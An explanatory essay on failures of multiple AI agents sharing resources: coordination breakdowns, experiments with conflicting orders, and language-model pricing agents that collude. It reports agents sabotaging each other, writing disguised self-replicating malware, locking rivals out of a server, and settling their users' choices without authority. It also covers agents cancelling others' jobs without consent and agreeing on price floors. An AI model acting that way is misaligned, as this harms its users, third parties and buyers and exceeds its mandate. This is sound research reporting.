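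A jammed queue recovers faster than an overfished lake, because it clears once the agents stop sending requests. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs an orderly queue would have completed, so the run shows that the agents wasted an enormous number of requests, but not how much work was lost. The company suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on a protocol, though it says this would depend on their instructions and on how inclined the model is to collaborate. GovSim's agents did better with such a forum, but only five agents had to agree.

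### Acting alike and coordinating

Anthropic says the queue flooded partly because copies of one model make similar choices in similar situations, even when they have thousands of options. In another experiment, 30 agents came online at the same moment to build a game together. Each had to name a branch, a separate line of work within the shared code, and 18 picked "mvp-game-loop". Agents in a writing workshop repeatedly called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though they had no guidance on subject.

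Similarity between agents also led to poor results in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player can cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives the individual a higher reward, but everyone does worse if all defect than if all cooperate. Although the agents could talk, they settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply lowered their rewards. Perhaps each planned to defect just before the others, and their identical reasoning led them all to choose the same round.

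None of this requires coordination, since each of the 18 agents would presumably have chosen the same branch name on its own. An experimenter can test for coordination by changing what one agent does, or what the others believe it will do, and seeing whether the others adjust. The distinction matters for the remedy, because cutting off messages can stop agents that coordinate by talking but won't change the behavior of agents that merely act alike. The same problem can arise with pricing agents.

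Acting alike helps when agents need to make the same choice and hurts when they need to make different ones. Yuan and colleagues tested both cases with two copies of the Qwen model and eight targets, such as coloured balls. In one version, a target counted only if both copies picked it at the same moment, and the pair finished in time in 97% of trials. In the other, a target counted only if exactly one copy picked it, and the success rate fell to 41%. When the targets were balls and the model's randomness was switched off, the copies never finished the second version. Both picked the same ball, noticed the collision, and switched to the same alternative. Calling one copy "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't help, because the names didn't specify which ball each copy should take.

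Randomness can only partly solve this. If two agents choose independently from eight targets using the same probabilities, they will pick the same target at least an eighth of the time, and they do that well only when all eight are equally likely. To finish in the minimum four steps, they must also avoid each other with six, four and two targets left. Their best chance is 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%, however capable the model is. They need some difference between them and a rule that uses it. When each copy first worked out whether a target needed one agent or two, and then used its role to claim a share, the pair succeeded in at least 99% of trials in both versions.

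Five agents can therefore save the lake by all doing the same thing, catching 10 tonnes each, but in a full queue some agents have to wait while others go.

*Kant-Q* (2026) uses identical agents to avoid overuse on a simplified version of GovSim's lake. The agents are simple learning programs instead of language models. During training they all try the same catch at the same time, so each learns what happens when everyone does it. They settled on 10 tonnes each for all 12 months, with no overuse, and 200 agents did the same on a proportionally larger lake. The method relies on the agents being identical, and a greedy newcomer like GovSim's would presumably do as much damage here as it did there.

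Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more than its test agents did, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. But many agents facing the same situation could still all make the same bad decision.

### When saving fish also limits supply

Suppose the agents on the lake sell their catch. Agreeing to cut it from 12 tonnes each to 10 saves the fishery. A further cut to 8 has no conservation benefit, because the lake already refills completely at 10, but it could still raise the agents' income. If a total catch of 50 tonnes a month sells for $3,000 a tonne and 40 tonnes sells for $4,000 a tonne, the smaller catch brings in $160,000 instead of $150,000, and buyers get less fish at a higher price. Both agreements are promises between rivals to catch less, so an observer has to know how fast the fish breed to tell conservation from a cartel. GPT-4 Turbo's agents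 in GovSim sometimes argued for limits below the sustainable one, but GovSim has no buyers, so their caution could harm only the agents themselves.

US competition authorities had to judge a real agreement of this kind in 1997. The government already capped the yearly catch of Pacific whiting and reserved 34% of the main quota for ships that both catch and process fish. Four companies owned or chartered all the licensed ships in that group. The cap protected the whiting, but each company could catch as much as it liked until the group's share ran out, so they raced one another for the fish.

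Mundt MacGregor, the law firm for one of the companies, explained the damage in its *Whiting Conservation Cooperative Request For Business Review Letter* (1997), which cites Hardin's essay. If one company left fish in the water, another would take them. The companies therefore used too many ships, processed the catch wastefully, and had little reason to slow down to avoid scarce salmon and rockfish. They proposed to divide the quota among themselves in fixed proportions and expected productivity to rise by 18 to 24%.

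An agreement among all competitors in a sector on how much each will produce would normally look like a cartel. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Approves Fish Catchers/Processors Proposal* (1997) said this one was unlikely to harm competition, because the government had already fixed the total catch. In a later letter about a similar cooperative for Alaskan pollock, the Department of Justice (2000) explained further that consumer prices depend on how much fish reaches the market. Ending the race to catch fish would not reduce that amount, and less wasteful processing might increase it.

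The approval depended on limits. The whiting companies could not discuss purchasing, processing, marketing or sales with one another, except where the government already allowed it, and the cooperative could expel a member that did. According to *Cooperatives in US fisheries* (Kitts and Edwards, 2003), the companies also agreed to catch their full allocation, and catching less would have drawn the attention of the competition authorities. In the pollock letter, the Department of Justice reserved the right to act if the arrangement harmed competition in practice.

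A crowded job queue could work in a similar way. If the operator sets the total number of jobs and the agents only decide the order, their agreement doesn't reduce the amount of work done.

Whether US law protected buyers from price agreements depended on where they lived. Three of the four whiting companies belonged to an export association whose members had government permission to agree on surimi prices in certain foreign markets, and most American surimi went abroad.

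Courts had been less accommodating when fishermen set the limits themselves. Kitts and Edwards describe a 1939 case in which a fishermen's union threatened to cut off canneries that bought from anyone else. The union argued that it was protecting fish stocks. The judge praised the motive but ruled that it did not justify the coercion. Two years later, another court ruled against a sardine fishermen's association that had kept an outsider from selling to the local canneries. That judge wrote that a professed interest in conservation did not free the association from competition law when no proper authority controlled its actions.

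A 1934 law lets fishermen sell jointly and agree on minimum prices, provided they don't raise prices unduly or force others to join. Kitts and Edwards could not say how a court would apply the law to a cooperative that deliberately caught less than its quota. When a stock is overfished, catching less now can mean more fish for buyers later, but until the stock recovers, buyers pay more, as they would under a cartel.

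## Agents with conflicting orders in one workspace

The whiting companies could all gain from the same agreement, but agents that work for different people sometimes have contradictory orders, and then no agreement can give everyone what they asked for. In the research that produced the flooded job queue, Anthropic also gave three copies of one model contradictory orders for a single program.

### Three languages for one program

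The program was the backend of an application (the part that runs on a server), written in Python. One agent had orders to move it to the programming language Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. Each agent worked from its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), and the backend was on a fourth machine where the agents had administrator rights. Nobody told the agents about one another. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs with each model. It based the set-up on behaviour it had seen in real use but gives no details of those cases.

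A fight over a backend can start without anyone intending harm. Suppose the Rust agent installs its version and later finds Go running in its place. It knows only that something removed its work. It reinstalls Rust and adds a script that reinstalls it whenever it disappears. The Go agent now sees its work vanish within seconds every time, which looks much more like sabotage, so it writes a script to stop the Rust agent's script.

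In Anthropic's runs, every model soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents shut down one another's programs, disabled one another's accounts and wrote self-replicating malware. Some disguised their malicious code as another agent's work or as routine system monitoring.

### Lockouts and truces

Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. In some, one agent won by force, usually by locking the others out of the machine. In others, all but one agent refused to continue. Some runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted, and some never settled.

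Most runs with the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or didn't settle. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, or about 118 of 120. Sonnet 5 came second, according to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a LessWrong post that goes through Anthropic's charts. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours, while dozens of runs with the oldest models were still unsettled after four hours.

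Anthropic thinks the older models did badly because they kept failing to consider what the other agents were trying to do. An agent that wonders why another keeps installing Go can guess that somebody asked for it, and then has no reason to treat the other agent as an enemy. In many of the truces, the agents apologised in notes attached to the code, removed their malware, explained the contradictory orders and asked for a human. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", referring to a background program it had disguised.

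The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. In some runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out, later reversed this, and then agreed to a truce. Anthropic counted these runs as truces. It found that the Mythos models often locked out the other agents before making peace, because a model that is better at carrying out tasks can also use force sooner. On a real company's server, a lockout could affect people as well as agents. When one Mythos Preview agent considered cutting off the others' access, it noted that doing so might harm "real colleagues".

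The percentages also don't measure how often such fights would happen at work. Anthropic deliberately wrote contradictory orders and gave the agents administrator rights. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, a commentary on the experiment, points out that these two conditions rarely occur together in normal use. All the agents were also Claude models, and three copies of one model may agree more easily than agents from three companies would.

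### A contest to choose the language

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the dispute by comparing how well the application performed in each language, and the winner kept the backend. In the run that Anthropic describes, the Rust agent proposed an objective test that it expected Rust to win. In its private reasoning, it called this "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself not to appear to be picking a measure because it favoured Rust. Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents conceded gracefully.

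The Rust user got everything they had asked for. The other two users got nothing, and their own agents had agreed to it.

The backend could end up in only one language, so two of the three users were bound to be disappointed. That alone doesn't make the outcome bad, but the way the agents reached it raises a problem. Drawing lots would have given each user a one-in-three chance. If Rust had, say, a 90% chance of winning a performance test, the Go and TypeScript users would have about a 5% chance each. By accepting the test, the Go and TypeScript agents gave up most of their users' chances without asking them.

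When sellers fix prices, an agent's principal gains at the expense of outsiders. Here, principals themselves lost because their agents were willing to compromise. Checking only for harm to outsiders would miss this.

The agents did nothing wrong by coordinating, because this setting doesn't rely on them to act independently. A single agent with all three orders would probably have noticed the contradiction before writing any code.

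Nobody had given the agents permission to choose the language. That choice belonged to whoever was responsible for the backend, and an agent ordered to use Go had no authority to decide that its user would accept Rust. The agents did not need permission to stop attacking one another, remove the malware and report the contradiction.

A performance test is still a much better way to settle a disagreement than malware, and a manager might have chosen the same method. The agents could have run the test, sent the results to a person and left the Python version in place until someone decided, which would have kept most of the test's value.

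### When to call in a human

The best reason to ask a person is that the right answer may depend on facts the agents can't see. Suppose the company's six developers all know Go and none knows Rust. Rust could do better on every performance test and still be a poor choice, because nobody could maintain the program. A manager could settle the matter in one sentence, and waiting for the answer would do little harm if the old Python version still worked.

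The agents need to ask someone with authority over the backend, or else all three users in one conversation. If the Go agent asks only its own user, that user will probably repeat the order to use Go.

Agents also need to ask a human early. Many of Anthropic's agents did, but only after they had attacked one another. *The Agents Called a Truce* therefore argues that agents shouldn't be left to judge when to stop. It proposes that the system halt the work when orders conflict or agents repeatedly overwrite one another, and that agents have no administrator rights. It also proposes that someone other than the agents check that each user got what they asked for, which would have exposed the problem with the contest.

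Removing administrator rights would have prevented most of the lockouts but would not have ended the dispute, because any agent that can change the backend can also undo another agent's changes. The rule for halting work therefore matters more. To apply it, the system only has to detect that two agents keep reversing each other's changes, without deciding which agent is right.

Asking for help causes problems when many agents do it at once, as Waymo's taxis did during the San Francisco power cut. People also use agents so that they don't have to supervise every step. A contradiction between two users' orders is a good reason to interrupt someone, but if an agent interrupted over every small overlap, people would soon learn to ignore it.

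How firmly an agent should hold to its orders is a harder question. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson wants agents that stay focused on their own task and don't take up a group's goals, but that also don't pursue their task by extreme means. In Anthropic's experiment, the agents that wrote malware held to their orders too firmly, and the agents that lost the contest gave theirs up too easily. An agent can avoid both failures by stopping, reporting the conflicting orders and waiting, but only if somebody answers.

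### One agent each, or one for everyone

Flatly contradictory orders are an extreme case. More often, people's requests compete for something scarce and a reasonable compromise exists. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested whether agents find that compromise. It covered 77 scenarios in four settings, with up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In each scenario, the researchers compared a coordinator, a single agent serving every user, with a team in which each user had their own agent and the agents could exchange messages.

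The teams did worse in all four settings. The table gives scores for Claude Opus 5 and then Claude Sonnet 5, as a percentage of the best possible result.

| Setting | Coordinator | Separate agents | What helped the separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% | A lead with instructions to rank jobs by value |
| Software release | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% | Telling every agent the order of priority |
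| Clinic appointments | 84.3% / 74.2% | 70.5% / 65.3% | Firm instructions to book urgent patients the same day |
| Group orders and bookings | About twice the teams' rate | – | Blocking checkout until the agent has read its messages |

In the first setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. One group of four had a budget of 100 million tokens but jobs that needed 288 million, so somebody had to decide which jobs to drop. In large teams, most agents did nothing. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted in teams of four, but 10% did in teams of sixteen. Without messages, the teams reached 7% of the best result with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

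Paliskara and colleagues then added a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own that directed the others. Adding a lead helped at every team size, even when the lead could only give advice. Leads told to rank jobs strictly by value beat the coordinator in teams of four and eight. That comparison is not quite fair, because every lead was told to put tokens where they did the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone.

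The software release shows that a lead is not enough. In its hardest scenario, four users each wanted a fix in the next release, and the fixes had to pass tests on one machine. The tests needed 130 minutes, but the release closed after 105. One fix closed a security hole and another corrected formatting for a tutorial due later that month, so the best plan was to drop the formatting fix. Every agent had instructions to let the least critical work wait, but each began with only its own user's account of what was urgent.

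The separate agents achieved 65% of the best plan's value with Opus 5 and 55% with Sonnet 5, compared with 79% for the coordinator. Adding a lead with no guidance cut the scores to 38% and 44%. When the researchers instead told every agent the release manager's order of priority, Opus 5 reached 97% without a lead. Sonnet 5 reached 95%, but only when the agents were also told to drop the last fix on the list. The researchers tested these remedies in only four or five runs per scenario, but the gains are large. The agents mainly lacked an agreed ranking, and a lead that didn't have one either only added another opinion to the discussion.

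The clinic had no free appointments, so fitting in an urgent patient meant moving a routine one. The agents succeeded with a patient only if they booked the urgent visit in time and found the displaced patient a new slot. The separate agents had the most trouble when the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, for example from a relative. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they succeeded for 57% of such patients, compared with 93% for the coordinator. When one call supplied all the facts, the gap was only four percentage points.

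Missing information explained only some of the failures. Of the patients that Opus 5's agents failed in the scattered cases, 57% had an agent that held all the facts by its last action and still didn't make the booking. Opus 5's agents often chose a later day to avoid displacing anyone, while Sonnet 5's agents often offered a waiting list, self-care advice or the emergency department.

Handing the problem to someone else was right in the code migration, but here it left urgent patients without appointments the clinic could have given them. The most effective instructions told agents to book a same-day appointment before ending the call and to act on information from other callers. Success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both scores are higher than the coordinator's, although the coordinator worked without those instructions.

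Letting agents message one another sometimes made their results worse. In the runs that allow a comparison, Opus 5's clinic agents succeeded for 81% of patients when they could not message one another and for 69.5% when they could. The agents that could not message could still see what others had done through the calendar and shared patient notes.

In the group orders, one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish or eating early because of a medication schedule. Someone had almost always sent this request to the agent that placed the order, but the agent often hadn't received it before checking out. When checkout was blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73% of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers simply reran them. Letting only a lead check out had almost no effect beyond rerunning, at 47%, since a lead that hasn't read the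 request can't honour it either.

### What a group score leaves out

These results make a good case for using one agent when a group of people can agree to share it. But the scores mostly measure how well the group did, and a group can do well by treating one member badly. In the computing-budget setting, the OpenAI and Alibaba agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Opus 5's agents never did so. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. (A Claude model judged whether the owners had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's.)

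A lead agent that ranks jobs by value can also leave a user with nothing, and its instructions described that as a normal outcome. That user ends up much like the Go user after the contest, but here the humans chose the rule in advance and told everyone which agent would decide. This makes the loss easier to defend, even if the user is just as unhappy with it.

Teams with a common goal can produce a similar trade-off. Anthropic found that groups of agents in simulated consulting and software firms came up with more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did.

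*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* notes that a single agent serving everyone still faces conflicting requests, users who know different things, and limits on what it may reveal to whom. Two rival companies are unlikely to trust one agent with both their secrets. Paliskara and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody may be able to appoint a lead when agents meet by chance in a shared workspace.

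The researchers plan to publish 74 of the scenarios, not including the software release, as a benchmark called MAMUBench. Running each scenario once with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, so few outside groups will be able to repeat the work cheaply.

### Avoiding clashes by working apart

Agents can also get in one another's way when they all have the same orders. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, using a shared forum and code repository. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few were merged. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

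Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Anthropic measured shared work by how much of an agent's files other agents had written, giving more weight to files the agent had largely written itself, so an agent that mostly wrote its own files couldn't raise its score much with a few small edits to other agents' files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with a good deal of shared work. All the games were bad, with baffling controls and a pace that didn't suit human players, so a high acceptance rate is weak evidence of a good product.

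Naming one agent as chief executive made little difference. *The Agents Called a Truce* argues that this agent had no power, since it could not cancel work or control a budget. That may be part of the reason, but the advisory leads in *Worse Together* helped even though they had no special control over the jobs either. They did have a rule for deciding which jobs mattered most, and it is much harder to write such a rule for what makes a fantasy game fun.

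Pairs of agents have had similar trouble. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes CooperBench, a set of more than 650 programming tasks in which two agents' changes are likely to conflict. The best agents, from an older generation of models, lost nearly half their ability when they worked in pairs, and letting them exchange messages had almost no effect. One agent warned its partner that a planned edit would cause a conflict, but the partner acknowledged the warning and made the edit anyway.

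Keeping to separate files is often sensible, and human programmers do it too, but it stops working when the job can't be divided. In another project, Anthropic had agents fix a long list of failing tests, which they could easily divide among themselves. They got stuck compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes.

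## Pricing agents that stop competing

Sellers that keep undercutting one another all lose by it, as coding agents do when they keep undoing one another's work, but the sellers' customers gain. Suppose two shops sell the same kettle. Each kettle costs the shop $20, and 100 people a week will buy one at any price up to $30. If both shops charge $30, each sells 50 kettles and makes $500. A shop that drops its price to $29.99 gets all 100 customers and makes $999. The other shop then sells nothing, so it cuts its own price, and this continues until the price is close to $20. At that point the shops make almost nothing and their customers together save about $1,000 a week.

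The shops charge the low price when they fail to coordinate, and buyers depend on that failure. Anthropic's agents failed in the same way when they all defected at once in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The shops' game has the same structure, but it also has customers, who would benefit if cooperation between the shops collapsed.

### How patient sellers have to be

The shops face each other again every week, so they can keep the price up without a contract. Each can charge $30 as long as the others do, and drop to $20 forever once anyone undercuts. Whether this threat works depends on δ, the weight a shop puts on next week's profit compared with this week's. If δ is 0.9, a dollar next week counts as 90 cents now. δ is lower if the shop is impatient or thinks the market may soon close.

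With *n* equal shops and a total weekly profit of Π at the high price, each shop makes Π/*n* a week. If it sticks to the price forever, that is worth

Π/*n* × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = Π/*n* × 1/(1 − δ).

A shop that undercuts by a cent makes almost the whole of Π this week and nothing afterwards. Sticking to the price is at least as good when

Π/*n* × 1/(1 − δ) ≥ Π, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

| Shops | Weekly profit each at $30 | One week's profit from undercutting | Lowest δ at which the price holds |
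|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $500 | about $1,000 | 1/2 |
| 3 | $333 | about $1,000 | 2/3 |
| 8 | $125 | about $1,000 | 7/8 |

More sellers make the agreement harder to keep, because each gives up a smaller share of the profits for the chance to take the whole market. But even with many sellers, the agreement doesn't require much patience. A shop that values money a year from now at 95% of money today has a weekly discount factor δ of about 0.999, which would be enough to sustain the agreement among roughly a thousand shops. Markets with a thousand sellers rarely behave like cartels, so something other than impatience must usually prevent it. The sellers also have to settle on the same high price without discussing it, notice when somebody cuts it, and believe that the others will respond.

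Software could help with the second of these. If rivals take *k* weeks to respond, the undercutter has the market to itself for *k* weeks, and the condition becomes δ^*k* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. With δ at 0.9, two shops can tolerate a delay of up to six weeks, while eight shops can tolerate only one. Clark and Ershov (2023) make the same point about pricing programs in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*: a shop gains little from cutting its price when a rival's program can detect and match the cut almost at once.

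### Programs that learn by trial and error

The condition specifies when a high price can last, but not how sellers would reach it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed that simple programs could reach one on their own. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the profit expected from each price in each situation. A Q-learning program usually picks the price with the highest expected profit, sometimes tries another at random, and corrects the table entry for the chosen price after seeing the result.

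Two such programs set prices in a simulated market. They could not send messages and started with no knowledge of the market. Prices settled a little below the monopoly level (the price a single owner of both firms would choose) and well above the competitive one. After one program cut its price, the other punished it for a while, and then both gradually returned to the old price. Collusion was weaker with three or four sellers, but still substantial.

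The result is now mostly of historical interest. The programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, although prices began to rise much earlier. A shop that changes its prices daily would need several centuries to get through that many rounds, and a firm was unlikely to wait that long.

### German petrol stations

Something similar may have happened with commercial pricing software within about a year. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Since 2013, German stations have had to report every price change in real time. The rule was meant to help drivers find cheap petrol, but it also lets each station track its rivals' prices.

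No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers looked for sudden shifts in how many times a day a station changed its prices, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these shifts occurred within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations met the test, most of them in mid-2017.

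A station with a better manager might both buy the software and earn more even without it, so simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead. The researchers instead predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a head office that subsidises the software affects all its stations, whoever manages them.

The most useful comparison was between markets with different numbers of stations. If the software raised margins by forecasting demand better, a station without local competitors should gain as much as any other.

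| Local market | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No significant change |
| Two stations, one adopts | None |
| Two stations, both adopt | +3.2 cents a litre, or about 38% |

The gain appeared only where two programs faced each other. An early draft by Assad put it at 28%, and that lower figure still circulates. The published version (Assad, Clark and colleagues, *Journal of Political Economy*, 2024) extended the finding to three-station markets, where margins also rose only if all three stations adopted pricing programs.

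Margins started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing software. Around the same time, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This fits the threat in the kettle example, since a station gains little from a cut that its rival matches within minutes. To drivers, such quick matching would look like fierce competition.

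This is the best evidence from a real market, but it is indirect. The researchers inferred which stations had the software and could not see whether two neighbouring stations had bought it from the same supplier, which might have coordinated them. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

### Language models as sellers

A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about markets, so it doesn't need centuries of practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, ran two GPT-4 agents for 300 rounds in almost the same market as Calvano's programs. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention collusion, price wars, or that its competitor was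 also a machine.

Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how far. Agents reminded not to undermine profitability set clearly higher prices than agents told that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. With the profitability reminder, the two firms' combined profit came close to a monopolist's. A shop owner could easily write either instruction without thinking about competition law. In a later version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that the results still hold with GPT-5.2, a much stronger model.

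Anthropic tested larger groups in the research that produced the flooded job queue and the fight over the backend. Three to eight agents sold goods bought at the same wholesale price, each with the goal of maximising its own profit. Given a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One agent had already argued in round 1 that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which niche.

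With every direct channel removed, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but equal prices alone don't prove it. Identical sellers competing fiercely would also end up at one price, close to the wholesale price, and copies of one model might choose the same price without looking at the board. To tell whether the agents colluded, an experimenter would need to know how far the price was above cost and what happened when one agent changed it. The agreement on price floors is much stronger evidence of collusion, and cartels have also appeared in a test where models run vending machines.

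### More sellers, and sellers that differ

Real markets often have more than two sellers, and the sellers may use different software. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied both, mostly using agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They made an agent patient or short-sighted by changing the period, set in its prompt, over which it should maximise profit.

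| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |

The drop from three sellers to five fits the patience condition, but the rise from two to three does not. The rise may occur partly because a larger group has more to gain from raising prices. In the market Calvano's programs used, going from two sellers to four lowers the competitive price from about 1.47 to 1.33 and raises the monopoly price from 1.93 to 2.05. Two sellers can therefore raise the price by about 31% before reaching the monopoly level, while four can raise it by 54%.

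Those last figures come from *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), whose results for four sellers are less reassuring. Lee used cheap models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with as little reasoning as each would allow, and measured how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit they captured. Markets with four Claude sellers captured 79% of it, four Gemini sellers 72%, and four DeepSeek sellers 24%. Four GPT sellers captured none because their prices drifted above the monopoly level, which drove some customers away and left the rest paying more than a monopolist would charge.

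The products in Lee's market differ slightly, so a seller who undercuts the others can't take every customer. This makes a high price easier to sustain. With Lee's figures, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain the monopoly price if each seller values next round's profit at least about 0.56 times as much as this round's. For four sellers of identical goods, the minimum is 0.75.

Mixing models did not reliably protect buyers either. Lee found no significant difference in collusion, on average, between mixed markets and single-model markets. Mixed markets that included Gemini had more collusion than single-model markets of the same models, and those that included Claude had less. Only the market with one seller of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Keppo and colleagues found that differences between sellers undermine collusion, but this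 may therefore depend on how the sellers differ. In their experiment, a larger and a smaller model kept prices almost as high as two equal ones, with the larger leading and the smaller following.

In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini opened with the highest price and settled at the highest price, but it earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which priced a few cents lower. A competition authority looking for the seller that raised the price would therefore find the least profitable of the three.

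How a firm sets up its agent also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, compared several arrangements in markets for identical goods, where competition should push the price almost down to cost. Agents that chose a price every round after reading the full history of their own and their rival's prices could keep prices high. Agents that only occasionally set the odds of charging various prices, using a summary of their own profits, moved towards the competitive price when they faced copies of themselves. When the researchers mixed the two arrangements, one agent sometimes set a high price that the other regularly undercut, and both stayed above cost. An auditor who read only the prompt and the model's name would miss the effect of these arrangements.

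A seller could also tell its agent not to collude. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested such a ban on pairs of firms that chose how much of two products to make. According to Lee, the ban had no effect when it appeared only in the prompt, but outside enforcement reduced collusion. Keppo and colleagues, however, found that GPT-5-mini responded to an instruction to avoid collusion. A seller therefore can't safely rely on the instruction, and one that profits from collusion has little reason to give it.

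### Learned punishment or poor learning

Economists disagree about why simple learning programs end up with high prices. Calvano and colleagues argue that their programs learned to punish undercutting, as a human cartel does. Critics think the programs failed to learn that undercutting is profitable.

A small example shows how bad learning could raise prices. Suppose each of two sellers earns 10 when both price high, 6 when both price low, 15 when it alone prices low and 2 when it alone prices high. Pricing low earns more whatever the rival does. But if the sellers' pricing programs happen to experiment with low prices in the same rounds, each records 10 for a high price and 6 for a low one, and learns to price high. If they then stop experimenting, neither learns that pricing low alone earns 15. Prices can stay high this way without any threats, and the programs don't need to remember the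 last round.

Calvano and colleagues knew that high prices could come from a failure to learn rather than from collusion. They cited earlier work on programs that chose quantities, in which short-sighted programs with no memory held back output even more than far-sighted ones did. Programs without memory can't carry out threats, so Calvano and colleagues suspected that these had failed to learn. In their own experiment, they therefore didn't accept high prices as proof of collusion and also checked how the programs responded to a price cut. The programs punished the cut temporarily and then gradually returned to their earlier prices, which convinced Calvano and colleagues that the collusion was real. They added that firms would soon drop software that was bad at making money.

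*Less than meets the eye* (2024) challenges that reading by showing that high prices emerge quickly even among programs without the memory and foresight that punishment requires. The paper attributes both the high prices and the apparent punishment to programs experimenting at the same time and being slow to revise what they have learned, with neither causing the other. If sellers keep prices high only because they haven't noticed a better option, exploring more thoroughly should bring prices down. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) tested this in *Collusion by mistake* and found evidence that it can.

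These tests show that high prices can arise without threats, but they don't show that programs never learn real threats. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) accept that programs sometimes reach high prices even in markets where collusion is impossible by design. They argue that other programs learn real collusive strategies, and that the outcome depends on how, and how much, the programs explore. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) used a market simple enough that the programs' strategies can be read directly. The most successful programs had learned to keep their behaviour when it went well and change it when it didn't, a rule that punishes a rival's price cut.

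Bichler and colleagues' experiments suggest that neither kind of high price is inevitable. They paired seven standard learning programs in every combination, including each with a copy of itself, in a market for identical goods. Among six of the programs, 20 of the 21 pairings ended near the competitive price after ten million rounds. The seventh program, which favours options it has tried less often, kept prices near the ceiling when it faced its own copy.

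For language models, the strongest test comes from Fish and colleagues, who reset their simulation to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set a higher price than in the original run. The average rise was only about 5% of the gap between cost and the monopoly price, so worry about price wars explains some of the behaviour but perhaps not most of it. The agents also tended to lower their prices for several rounds after a rival's cut, which is consistent with punishment. In Lee's mixed markets, by contrast, the Gemini sellers responded to only about one in five new undercuts once prices had settled. If a cartel's leader responded that rarely, the other members would have a reason to cheat.

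The explanation makes no difference to buyers, as Keppo and colleagues point out, but it affects what will happen to prices as the software improves. If high prices come from poor learning, better software should bring them down, because each seller has a reason to find the profit it is missing. If they come from threats, better software will make the threats faster and more reliable. The German results point towards the second explanation, since margins rose after a year of experience and stations had become quicker to match cuts. Economists disagree in the same way about trading programs.

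### What the law can reach

Competition law mostly depends on whether sellers made an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, doesn't require sellers to compete. In a talk, Fish, Shorrer and Gonczarowski (2025) quote Judge Richard Posner: "it just forbids their agreeing or conspiring not to compete". If two shops separately notice that price cuts don't pay, and so leave their prices at $30, they usually haven't broken the law.

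Anthropic's two versions of the pricing game fall on opposite sides of this line. In one, the agents' messages about price floors look like an ordinary cartel, though a court would have to decide how far the owners are responsible for what their agents agreed. In the other, the prosecutor's only evidence would be a public list of identical prices. Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own initiative would not break competition law in most countries, even if the software learned to keep prices high.

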